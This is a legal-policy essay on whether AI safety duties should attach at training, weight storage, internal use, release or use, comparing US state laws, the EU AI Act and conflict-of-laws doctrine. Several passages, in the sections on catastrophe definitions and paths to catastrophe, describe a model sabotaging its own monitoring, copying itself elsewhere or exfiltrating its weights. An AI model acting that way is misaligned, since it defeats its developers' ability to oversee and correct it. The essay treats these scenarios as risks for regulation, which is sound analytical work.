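# Which stage of an AI model's life should legal safety duties attach to?

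## The stages of a model's life and what it means for a duty to attach

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, built at or near the limit of what current methods allow. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that oblige the companies making such models to assess and reduce the risk of very large harms. Any law of this kind needs an anchor, which is a fact about a model, an act, a place or a person that brings a legal duty into force. The anchor might be that a company has begun to train a model or has put one on sale, or that somebody is running one on a server in a particular country.

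The choice of stage matters because a model can be dangerous before a duty attaches. A duty that attaches only when a model goes on sale does not cover a model that its developer has been running in-house for six months, or a copy stolen the week before launch.

### From training to use

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer has the model predict missing words across a huge body of text. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that pre-training gives the model an internal representation of language general enough for tasks nobody trained it to do. The developer then trains the model further on smaller, chosen sets of data (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs (reinforcement learning). Throughout training, the developer controls the data, the method and the decision to stop. If the developer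 rents its computers, their owner also has some control, since it can at least cut off access.

Training produces a file of numbers called the weights. Anyone with this file and suitable software can run the model, and the file is easy to copy. So whoever has a copy controls the weights, whether that is the developer, perhaps a cloud company that stores the file, or someone who steals it.

The next stage is internal use. Before any customer sees the model, the developer's staff can use it to write code or run experiments, sometimes as an agent that takes many steps with little supervision. At this stage, hardly anyone except the developer can watch the model or stop it.

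Release is the decision to let others use the model, and it takes two forms. A developer that hosts the model keeps the weights and answers requests over the internet, so it can still filter requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the weights and gives up these controls, because anyone can download and run the model and no one can recall the copies.

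Inference is running the trained model to produce an output. It happens on a particular computer, whose operator may be the developer, a cloud company or, for an open-weight model, anyone with good enough hardware. Use is the stage at which a person chooses the request and acts on the answer. Laws differ on who deploys a model. Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, the developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. In the EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is the person or body using the system.

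In practice the stages overlap. Developers use half-finished models internally and keep training models they have already released. A general-purpose model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", according to European Commission guidance quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. Anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after it reaches the market, is part of the same lifecycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). An outsider who modifies the model can start a new lifecycle only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training).

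### An invented case

Suppose a company headquartered in California trains a model partly in Texas and partly in Norway. It keeps a copy of the weights in Ireland. It serves the model from computers in Singapore to a user in Brazil, who uses the answers in an attack that causes harm in Japan.

| Fact | Place | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Company's management and internal use | California | The company |
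| Training | Texas and Norway | The company; the owners of the data centres |
| Stored copy of the weights | Ireland | The company; the storage provider |
| Inference | Singapore | The company; the operator of the servers |
| Use | Brazil | The user; the company, through filters and account bans |
| Harm | Japan | The Japanese authorities, mostly after the event |

Six countries have some connection with this one attack, and the country that suffers has the least control over what led to it.

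### Four questions inside one

Asking whether a given law "applies" to this company raises four questions: what brings the duty into force, who owes it (the addressee), which state's law governs, and what the duty requires.

New York's statute keeps a duty's anchor, addressee, territory and content fairly separate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above a set amount of compute, and anchors its basic duties to that training. The duties fall on that developer, but the heavier ones apply only to large developers, whose annual revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. A separate section limits the Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic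 risk, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The invented company is a frontier developer if its model is large enough, and a large frontier developer if it also has enough revenue. Yet the Act does not cover the model, because nothing in the story happens in New York. A few customers in Manhattan would probably change that, even though the model would be just as dangerous as before.

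The EU's AI Act uses a single phrase to settle when duties attach, who bears them and where they apply, while New York treats these questions separately. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it and places it on the market, which means first making it available on the Union market. This keeps the drafting short but makes the starting point harder to change. A legislator who wanted the duties to begin earlier, at training, would also have to specify which of the world's training runs concern the EU, because the law could no longer rely on the reference to the Union market.

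A statute can also tie different duties to different triggers. Under SB 53, in the copy held in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a framework if it is a large frontier developer, and must publish a transparency report on a model when it deploys that model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

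Legislators have come closest to agreeing on the last of the four questions, what the duty requires. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine frameworks and found that they converged on requiring a published safety framework, risk assessment and mitigation. They differed on who owes these duties and which models and harms the duties cover. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have bound developers, auditors and the operators of computing clusters. SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers.

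### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with numbers. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must stem from what a frontier developer does with a frontier model: its "development, storage, use, or deployment". It counts as catastrophic if that conduct would contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that costs more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. Either is enough. The model must also have done one of three things:

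- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information already publicly accessible in much the same form elsewhere, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

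New York uses the same figures and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses these figures. The governor signed the act in July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it takes effect in January 2027. The figures are somewhat arbitrary. CSIS records that the American bills started from 100 deaths and that the final text of SB 53 lowered the figure to 50.

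The EU's counterpart, "systemic risk", is defined without a casualty figure. It is a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples ranging from major accidents and weapons development to discriminatory content and harm to democratic processes. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a voluntary code that providers can follow to comply. The code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;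 loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. No American statute in the CSIS comparison covers harmful manipulation.

The two definitions also treat place differently. Sixty deaths in Osaka would meet the Californian threshold as easily as sixty in Los Angeles, while the European definition depends on impact on the Union market. The difference may be small in practice, since a model that could cause such harm in Japan could usually cause it in Europe too, provided people there can access it. The Californian definition is more useful for comparing anchors because it sets a size of harm and excludes matters such as biased content, for which quite different rules may be appropriate.

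### Four paths to catastrophe

The statutes list what a model might do, but the stage at which a duty should attach depends more on how the model comes to be in a position to do it. This can happen in four main ways.

One case is misuse of a hosted model. A user in Brazil asks for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and the filters fail. The developer still holds the weights and sees the requests, so it has a chance to refuse them and can close the account when it notices the misuse.

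Another risk is loss of control inside the developer. The code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can happen whether or not the model has customers. A model used in the Californian office could sabotage its own monitoring or copy itself elsewhere before the company had sold anything. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use.

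If someone breaks into the Irish store and steals the weights, or an employee takes the file, the developer loses control over how that copy is used. The thief can run the model with no filters and no monitoring. The model itself could also be responsible for the theft, since the code's glossary defines "exfiltration" to include a transfer of the weights by the model and "insider threats" to include AI systems with access to the company's sensitive resources. Theft and loss of control can therefore be the same event.

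The remaining path is harmful modification of openly released weights. The developer releases the model lawfully, and someone else trains it to stop refusing harmful requests or teaches it a dangerous skill. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders can fine-tune a model without knowing how its builders made it, and that the builders may not know this is happening or why. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly and materially changed what an open-weight model could do, using far less than a third of the original compute. The report gives no figures, so it is unclear how often this happens. But if it is right, a modifier could make a model much more dangerous while staying well below the compute threshold at which the Commission would treat them as the provider of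 a new model.

Wang and colleagues would object to organising the subject around the model at all. They argue that because the same model can write children's stories and screen job applicants, rules aimed at the model can target only technical properties such as compute, which are poor proxies for many of the harms. They recommend regulating use cases and impacts across the whole "risk chain". This seems right for hiring or lending, but it is much less convincing for the paths above. A model that escapes its developer's control has no use case in the relevant sense, and a thief will not comply with rules about use. These cases weaken their doubts about targeting the model more than their advice to look along the whole chain.

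### Five tests for an anchor

Given a path and a candidate anchor, five things decide whether the pairing is any good.

1. Does the anchor cover the path at all? If a model never leaves the company, a duty that begins with release never begins.
2. Does the duty apply before the harm?
3. Can the addressee prevent the harm?
4. Can a regulator see the anchoring fact?
5. How cheaply can a company avoid the duty by moving something?

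SB 53 shows why timing needs its own test. Its list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, but only where death or bodily injury results. Under that item, a theft that has not yet hurt anyone triggers no report, even though a warning would be most useful then. The statute does better in requiring a large developer's framework to describe how it secures unreleased weights, because that duty applies before any theft.

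Whether a developer can prevent harm depends on whether it controls the model at the time. A developer that hosts its model can do a great deal about misuse on the day it happens, while one that releases the weights can do a great deal before publication but almost nothing afterward. If a duty to stop harmful modifications began at publication, the developer of an open-weight model could not fulfill it.

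When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, the state legislature requires it to consider whether people can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. A definition can meet the first criterion without meeting the second. Training compute is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), but outsiders may find the estimate hard to check.

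Moving is easiest where the anchor is a file or a server. The invented company could send the Irish copy of its weights to another country over a network and rent machines outside Singapore. Moving its researchers out of California would be far harder, and it cannot move its customers at all. Companies can also move things on paper by splitting into separate legal entities. SB 53 partly guards against this by counting affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold.

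An anchor will rarely do well on all five criteria. Release is easy to see, but by then the theft may already have happened. Internal use comes early, but outsiders can barely see it, so California depends on developers' own summaries. Failing on coverage is worse than failing on visibility or cost of avoidance, because an anchor that misses a path gives no protection there. An anchor that is hard to observe, or that a company could avoid at some expense, still binds the companies that intend to comply.

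## How conflict of laws chooses between the place of an act and the place of its effects

In the invented case, a company acts in several countries and people are hurt in another. Conflict of laws, the field that decides whose law governs conduct that crosses borders, has long dealt with such cases, mostly in disputes over accidents and faulty goods. Which country's law applies depends on whether the case is a private claim or a regulator's action.

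If victims sue for compensation, the claim is private, and the court may decide it under another country's law. An Irish judge can apply the Japanese law of negligence. A regulator applies its own law, so the only question is how far that law reaches. California's attorney general, for example, does not enforce the AI Act. Safety duties on developers are mostly regulation, but the rules for private claims are still worth studying because their drafters had to give reasons for preferring one place to another.

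### Private claims under Rome II

In every EU member state except Denmark, *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, determines which country's law governs claims that do not arise from a contract. That can be the law of a country outside the EU. The regulation excludes administrative matters, defamation and nuclear damage, so an AI-assisted attack on a reactor could fall under other rules.

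Suppose people hurt in the attack sue the company in Ireland and the Irish court accepts the case (whether it may is a separate question). The governing law depends on the connecting factor, the fact that ties a case to one country's law.

| Rule in Rome II | Connecting factor | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4(1), general rule | Place of the direct damage | Japanese law |
| Article 4(2) | Habitual residence shared by both sides | Californian law, if the victim is a Californian on holiday in Japan |
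| Article 5, product liability | Victim's residence, then place of acquisition, then place of damage, provided the company marketed the product there | Japanese law if the company sells in Japan; probably Brazilian law if it sells in Brazil but not in Japan |
| Article 7, environmental damage | Place of damage or, if the claimant prefers, place of the event that caused it | Japanese law, or the law of California, Texas, Norway, Singapore or Brazil, depending on what counts as the event |
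| Article 16, overriding mandatory rules | The court's own country | Irish and EU rules of this kind, whatever law governs the rest |
| Article 17, rules of safety and conduct | Place and time of the event | The court considers the local safety rules, perhaps California's, as a fact |

The general rule counts only direct damage. If a victim was supporting relatives in Peru, the relatives' loss of income does not make Peruvian law apply. Von Hein's *Forward to the Past*, a study of AI in European conflict of laws, gives the economic case for this rule. People who create a risk can usually anticipate that it may cause harm abroad, and the rule makes them bear costs that they would otherwise leave to other countries. Victims can rely on the standards of the place where they chose to be and insure themselves accordingly. A court may depart from the rule if the case is manifestly more closely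 connected with another country, for example through a contract between the two sides, but bystanders in Osaka have no contract with the company.

It is unclear whether a model counts as a product under the product liability rule in Article 5. When von Hein wrote, EU product liability law covered physical goods. Lawyers could extend it to standard software on a disc, but they disagreed about software written for one customer. The 2024 directive that replaced the old one expressly includes software, which makes it more likely that Article 5 covers a model. If the company could not reasonably foresee that anyone would market such a product in the country whose law the sequence selects, the law of the country where the company resides applies instead.

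Every step of that sequence presupposes marketing. If a thief takes the weights before launch, or the model escapes during internal use, the company has not marketed it anywhere, and Article 5 does not expressly cover the case. A court would probably apply the general rule or, as a last resort, use the company's residence. A private-law rule that depends on marketing therefore has trouble with the same two cases as a safety duty that begins with release.

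Article 7 comes closest to letting the place of the act decide. The justification given in Rome II's preamble is preventive action, correction of harm at its source and the principle that the polluter pays. If the attack opened the valves of a chemical plant on Osaka Bay, the claimants could choose between Japanese law and the law of the place where the event that caused the damage occurred, and would presumably choose the stricter. Catastrophic harm from AI resembles pollution more than a car crash, since a large enterprise endangers people who never dealt with it. But the article applies only to damage to a natural resource, such as water, land or air, and to any harm that results from it. An engineered virus that infected only people would probably fall outside it.

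The option also requires the court to decide where the event took place, which is usually much harder than locating the damage. The claimants would point to the decision in California to release a model with weak filters, while the company would point to the request in Brazil. Training is even harder to locate. Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, imagines an Italian company whose model and data sit on servers in the United States and Singapore while its staff work in India and Nigeria. A court might look for the operation's centre of gravity or hold that the training happened in all these places. Svantesson regards any single location as a legal fiction.

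The last two rules in the table allow a court to consider a second country's standards. Under Article 16, an Irish court could apply a duty from the AI Act even though Japanese law governed the rest of the claim, if it regarded that duty as mandatory. Whether the Act's duties have that status is unsettled. Under Article 17, a breach of a Californian safety rule could help to show that the company was careless by Japanese standards. The company could also cite its compliance with a lenient local rule, but this would not be a complete defence, because the court has to take such rules into account only as far as is appropriate.

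Even within the EU, the applicable law can depend on which country's court hears the case. Von Hein notes that France, Spain, the Netherlands and four other member states belong to a 1973 Hague convention on product liability, which takes precedence over Article 5 in their courts. Ireland is not a party to the convention.

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a separate rule for AI. Operators of high-risk systems would have been liable without proof of fault, but only for harm in the EU. Von Hein considered this a step backwards, closer to the American doctrine of the 1930s than to Rome II, because it dropped the shared-residence rule and the exception for closer connections. If a system operated in Freiburg had hurt somebody in Basel, Switzerland, the new liability would not have applied. It would not have covered the victims in Japan either, even if the company had done everything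 in Germany. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included no rules on civil liability or choice of law.

### How far a regulator's law may reach

Like most regulatory statutes, the Parliament's draft specified when its own law would apply, without addressing which country's law best suited the case. International law accepts several grounds for a state to apply its rules to conduct, and the most familiar is territory. Norway can regulate the training that happens in Norway, and Singapore can regulate the servers there. Under the nationality principle, a state can also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, so the United States could set rules for what the Californian company does in Norway. Japan has neither link, so it would have to rely on the effects principle, under which a state may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory.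 This ground is the most disputed, because in a connected economy much conduct has some effect almost everywhere.

A state's power to make a rule can extend further than its power to enforce it. Japan might pass a law that covers the company, but Japanese inspectors could not enter the office in California without American consent. Svantesson observes that states readily claim jurisdiction over online conduct but are reluctant to enforce one another's judgments. He proposes basing jurisdiction on "market sovereignty", under which a state's claim is justified where it can effectively shut the market to which the conduct relates.

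He sees this thinking in Article 2(1) of the AI Act, which covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are established. He is less happy with another part of the article, which covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if somebody uses the output in the Union. He finds it odd, for example, that the Act would apply if a system outside Europe generated sounds that ended up in music software sold in Europe. He would add a safeguard that lets courts weigh the interests involved, modeled on the doctrine that lets a court decline a case better heard elsewhere.

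Market sovereignty gives a regulator leverage over a company that wants customers in the regulator's country. It gives Japan much less leverage over a company that sells nothing there, and a stolen model can hurt people in a country where its developer never did business.

### The American presumption against extraterritoriality

American courts presume that an Act of Congress applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The Supreme Court set out the current test in *Abitron Austria GmbH et al. v. Hetronic International, Inc* (2023) and traced it through two earlier decisions.

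In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Court held that a federal securities statute did not cover purchases and sales made outside the country. It added that the presumption against extraterritoriality would be worthless if any domestic activity could defeat it. *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) laid out two steps. A court first asks whether Congress has unmistakably instructed that the provision apply to foreign conduct. The federal racketeering statute passed this step in part, because some of its underlying crimes plainly cover conduct abroad and at least one can happen only there. If Congress gave no such instruction, the court identifies the provision's "focus" (the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects) and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus occurred in the United States.

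*Abitron* concerned remote controls for construction equipment. Hetronic, an American manufacturer, sued a former distributor that had put Hetronic's trademarks on products sold mostly in Europe, and a jury awarded about $96 million for sales worldwide. The statute forbids uses of a mark in commerce that are likely to cause confusion. *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, reports that all nine justices agreed the statute did not cover every sale but "divided sharply" over the reason. Justice Sotomayor and three others thought a foreign sale could count as domestic if it was likely to confuse consumers in the United States. The majority of five held that the test was where the defendant used the mark. They reasoned that the likelihood of confusion only described which uses were unlawful, and that a test based on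 likely effects would nearly eliminate the presumption against extraterritoriality.

Courts would probably apply the same reasoning to a safety statute, because it too would forbid conduct because of what it is likely to cause. Suppose Congress required developers to assess catastrophic risk before training a large model and didn't specify whether the duty applied abroad. The relevant conduct would be training, so the duty would cover a training run in Texas but not one wholly in Norway, even if both models were equally dangerous to Americans. If Congress instead attached the duty to offering a model to American customers, it would cover the Norwegian model from the day of the offer. So when a federal statute doesn't specify its geographic reach, the stage it regulates also determines where it applies. The training rule would be hard to apply to the run in the invented case, which is split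 between Texas and Norway, because neither half by itself is the training of the model.

Justice Jackson's concurring opinion in *Abitron* suggests that conduct can continue after the defendant's last physical act. In her example, a German firm sells handbags under its own mark in Germany, and American students take them home and resell them. The firm is then using its mark in American commerce, although it never shipped anything there. By analogy, a court might find that a foreign developer who publishes open weights is deploying the model in the United States when Americans pass copies on. The analogy is loose, because Jackson relied on a trademark's function of identifying the source of goods.

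The presumption is a rule for reading statutes, so it doesn't limit what Congress may do. Congress could satisfy it with one clear sentence saying that a statute covers foreign training.

### What an American state may do about a model trained elsewhere

The limit on the states comes from the US Constitution, which gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it unduly, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause.

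The leading recent case concerns California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of pork from pigs confined cruelly, for instance without room to turn around. Justia's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) records the objection that farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost, because California imports almost all its pork. The pork producers who challenged the law conceded that it treated Californian farmers no better than others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*, they asked for an "almost per se" ban on state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state. As a fallback, they argued that the burden on other states outweighed the benefit to Californians.

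The Court rejected the near-automatic ban and voted five to four to uphold the dismissal of the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. In the separate opinions, as summarised by the Federalist Society, Chief Justice Roberts and three colleagues thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden and would have sent the case back for a lower court to consider the balancing test. Justice Kavanaugh added that such laws might also raise questions under other clauses, including the one that requires states to give full faith and credit to each other's laws and judgments.

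Scholars disagree about how much of the old limit survives. Denning (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, declares the extraterritoriality doctrine dead in his subtitle, while Badger (2025), in *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause*, writes of its persistence. The Court's opinion in *Ross* partly supports both views. A legal memo from the American Innovators Network (2025), an advocacy group, collects passages in which the Court left open the possibility that a state might violate the Constitution by regulating "wholly out-of-state conduct," particularly if the conduct has no harmful effects in that state and is not intended to have any. The group accepts that practical effects elsewhere are not enough by themselves to invalidate a law.

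On this reading, New York has a strong legal basis for setting conditions on models offered to New Yorkers, wherever the models were trained, as California did for pork sold in the state. Its basis is much weaker if the developer, the data centre and every user are in Texas. New York could argue that a model capable of starting a pandemic threatens its residents too, but it is unclear whether a risk counts as an effect. The RAISE Act's territorial limit largely avoids the problem.

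Critics of state AI laws argue that the reasoning in the pork case does not apply to AI. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* points out that a farmer can raise some pigs to Californian standards and the rest as before, whereas AI relies on national infrastructure from training to use. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Kevin Frazier argues that a laboratory spends months on one model and cannot train a separate version for each state, so one state's rule about training in effect applies everywhere. He treats the RAISE Act sponsor's promise to protect the whole country and the world as an admission of this wider effect.

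Frazier is right about the large pre-training run, but the argument is weaker against duties that don't affect training. A company that hosts its model can vary filters and access by location, and publishing a framework or reporting an incident requires no change to the model. The sponsor's remark proves little, since any measure that protects New Yorkers from a pandemic will also protect other people. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* objects that some state proposals impose costs on interstate commerce that far outweigh their local benefits. The balance would be different for a law meant to prevent mass casualties than for one that requires, say, labels on chatbots.

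The federal government has not yet pressed this argument hard. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on Commerce Clause and other grounds. The department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, but its complaint did not mention the law's possible interstate effects, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Others want courts to change the doctrine. Kalen (2026), in *Pork Producers, Product Bans, and Petering Out Formant Commerce Clause Extraterritoriality Inquiries*, would drop both the extraterritoriality inquiry and the balancing test and have courts look for intentional discrimination. The Cato Institute (2026), with AI laws in mind, wants a new doctrine against state laws that undermine the conditions for a functioning union.

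### When the effect comes too late

Rules based on the place of harm suit accidents that are frequent and insurable and that leave the defendant able to pay. A catastrophe has none of these features. If Japanese law starts to influence the company only after people in Japan have died, it is too late to protect them. The prospect of damages may also deter the company too little, because they could exceed everything it owns.

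The harm might also occur in any country, so the company cannot know in advance whether Japanese law, Peruvian law or both will apply, or what standard it has to meet. Von Hein's defence of the general rule depends on the defendant being able to foresee roughly where harm might occur. If a pathogen spread to ninety countries, an Irish court under Rome II might have to apply the law of each country to the injuries suffered there.

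These are good objections to waiting for the harm, but weaker objections to acting earlier based on where harm is expected. In Rome II, "damage" includes damage that is likely to occur, and the governing law also covers the measures a court may take to prevent injury, within the court's procedural powers. A resident of Osaka could in principle ask the Irish court for a preventive order under Japanese law. Proving the case would be difficult, since harm in Osaka may be unlikely even when the danger to the world as a whole is serious.

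People have begun to try preventive suits. In November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five leading AI companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). The complaint cites past cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings about worse. Two months earlier, lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had been sceptical of such suits. If the San Francisco suit succeeded, an order stopping development in California would also protect people in Osaka, and nobody would have to show where the harm would occur.

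A legislature is in a better position than a claimant, because it can attach a duty to an act and base its authority to impose that duty on the act's expected effects. Japan could require anyone who starts training a model above a certain size, anywhere in the world, to assess its risks, and justify this by the foreseeable danger to people in Japan. The duty would attach at training, long before any harm.

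American precedent supports only part of this. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), an antitrust case that *Abitron* quotes, the statute covered foreign conduct that was "meant to produce and did in fact produce" a substantial effect in the United States. A developer does not mean to cause a catastrophe, and a preventive duty must apply before any effect occurs. Japan would be relying on risk alone, which goes well beyond *Hartford Fire*.

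If Japan may do this, so may every other country. The majority in *Abitron* feared that the trademark system would collapse if enough countries policed foreign conduct for its effects at home, and the European Commission had told the Court that it would be "unseemly" for American law to police infringement in Germany. Svantesson calls it "hyper regulation" when the laws that apply to someone are too complex to obey and the risk of enforcement is real. How bad this would be for AI depends on what the duties require. Fifty countries could each demand a published safety framework, and one good document might satisfy nearly all of them. But a developer could not comply with both countries' laws if one required it to hand over details of a dangerous capability and the other forbade exporting them.

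Japan would also need some way to make the company comply. It could seize the company's assets in Japan, ask the American authorities for help, or threaten to exclude the company from the Japanese market. A country where the company has neither customers nor property could only ask the Americans for help. The company's managers and offices are in California, and that state's SB 53 already counts deaths abroad.

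## What the cases on data stored abroad show about location and control

The Irish copy of the invented company's weights is a file on a server, and courts have argued for more than a decade about files on servers in other countries. Those disputes concerned emails, social media profiles and search results. Judges and legislators have variously tried to decide whether a law applies by looking at where the server is, which company can open the file, or whom the file is about.

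### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013 James Francis, a magistrate judge in New York, found probable cause to believe that someone was using an MSN email account for drug trafficking, and issued a warrant for its contents. The government served the warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington State. Microsoft handed over the account data it kept in the United States, but the emails were in a subsidiary's data centre in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to retrieve them. The district court held Microsoft in contempt, which both sides had agreed to so that the company could appeal.

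The emails were stored in Dublin almost by accident. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), Microsoft's system put accounts there based on the country users gave when they signed up, which nobody checked. Staff at some of Microsoft's American offices could retrieve the emails with a database program. The record didn't show where the customer lived or their nationality.

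The appeal judges still ruled for Microsoft because of where the emails were stored. They applied the presumption against extraterritoriality, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which authorised the warrant, did not mention foreign servers. They held that the Act's focus was users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the emails, even if the employee seizing them was in America.

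The government had relied on *Marc Rich* (1983), in which the same court made a Swiss commodities trader give a grand jury the business records it kept abroad. The judges answered that the trader was handing over its own records, whereas Microsoft was storing a customer's emails. AI model weights normally belong to the developer, so even under the 2016 ruling, a grand jury investigating the Californian company could probably have demanded the Irish copy. The ruling would mainly have protected weights that a cloud company was storing for a customer.

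Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result, but wrote separately that the government's arguments were stronger than the majority acknowledged and urged Congress to revise a "badly outdated statute" (Lynch, 2016). He also doubted that a person's privacy has much to do with where a company stores their emails. The majority replied that even messages in the cloud have a discernible physical location.

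Google stored data differently from Microsoft. In February 2017 a magistrate judge in Philadelphia considered two warrants for Google accounts. Google split files into pieces, kept the pieces in different countries and moved them automatically, so a file's location could change after a warrant was signed but before it was served. Only Google staff in the United States could retrieve the data for investigators. If location had decided the case, American investigators could not have obtained the pieces held abroad, and they wouldn't have known which government to ask for help. The judge declined to follow the Microsoft ruling and held that any invasion of privacy would occur in the United States, when investigators read the emails.

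A developer can split a large set of weights across many machines in the same way. A rule based on where the file is stored would then have no single location to use, and the developer could change the result overnight by moving the weights.

### Possession, custody, or control

Congress settled the matter in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to produce data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant for the same emails. The Supreme Court found that this warrant had replaced the old one, which made the dispute moot (U.S. Supreme Court, 2018), and it vacated the 2016 judgment on 17 April 2018 (*United States v. Microsoft Corporation*, docket, 2017).

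The emails could have stayed on the same server while the rule changed. Under the old rule, a drug trafficker could put evidence out of easy reach by giving the wrong country on a sign-up form, a problem Judge Francis had pointed out. Neither the customer's answer nor the provider's choice of data centre matters under the new rule.

A company can still try to give up control. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) point out in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that the Act does not define "possession, custody or control". In civil cases, some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document, while others ask whether it could obtain it in practice. The difference matters most within corporate groups. According to an article in Global Data Review (2019), a European provider's American subsidiary may have to hand over data that its parent holds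 abroad, but only if the subsidiary itself has possession, custody or control of it.

In 2015 Microsoft announced a German cloud service in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom acted as trustee and controlled access to customers' data, so that Microsoft could not open the data alone. Microsoft stopped taking new customers in 2018 and later closed the service. A frontier developer would find such an arrangement much harder to operate under, because it needs its weights every day to serve customers and train the next version. Control is therefore a fairly stable basis for legal duties. A developer could easily move its weights to escape a duty based on location, but it would have to give up using them to escape one based on control.

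The CLOUD Act rule concerns evidence, so it lets American investigators obtain a file from Ireland but does not require anyone to guard it there. Congress could write a security duty in the same terms, covering every copy of a model's weights within a developer's control. It would bind the Californian company wherever it stored the weights, and could require it to encrypt each copy, log who opened it and delete it when it was no longer needed. But the duty would not cover a stolen copy, because the developer would no longer control it.

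A rule based on control also produces conflicts between states. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges in a paper on the Act that providers and their data may be subject to several countries' laws at once. Congress responded by authorising agreements with trusted governments that let each side's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers. The United States has agreements in force with Britain and Australia. They reduce conflict among allies but do little when a country forbids a company to comply.

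### Protection that travels

European law addresses the opposite concern, that foreigners will read data they should not. Since 1995 the EU has generally prohibited exports of personal data to countries without adequate protection, because companies could otherwise escape its privacy rules by sending the data abroad. The European Commission can declare a country's protection adequate, which lets data flow there freely. It has made such a decision for participating American companies three times.

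Complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, led to the first two decisions being overturned. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Schrems complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States. The Irish regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had approved such transfers in a decision known as Safe Harbour. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015) that national regulators may examine complaints despite a Commission decision, that "adequate" protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's own, and that Safe Harbour was invalid.

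In *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), the CJEU struck down the Privacy Shield, which the Commission had adopted to replace its first arrangement. The court found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them before an independent body. It upheld the standard contracts that companies can use instead of an adequacy decision, but the exporter must check whether the recipient can honour the contract under local law, and must stop sending data if it cannot.

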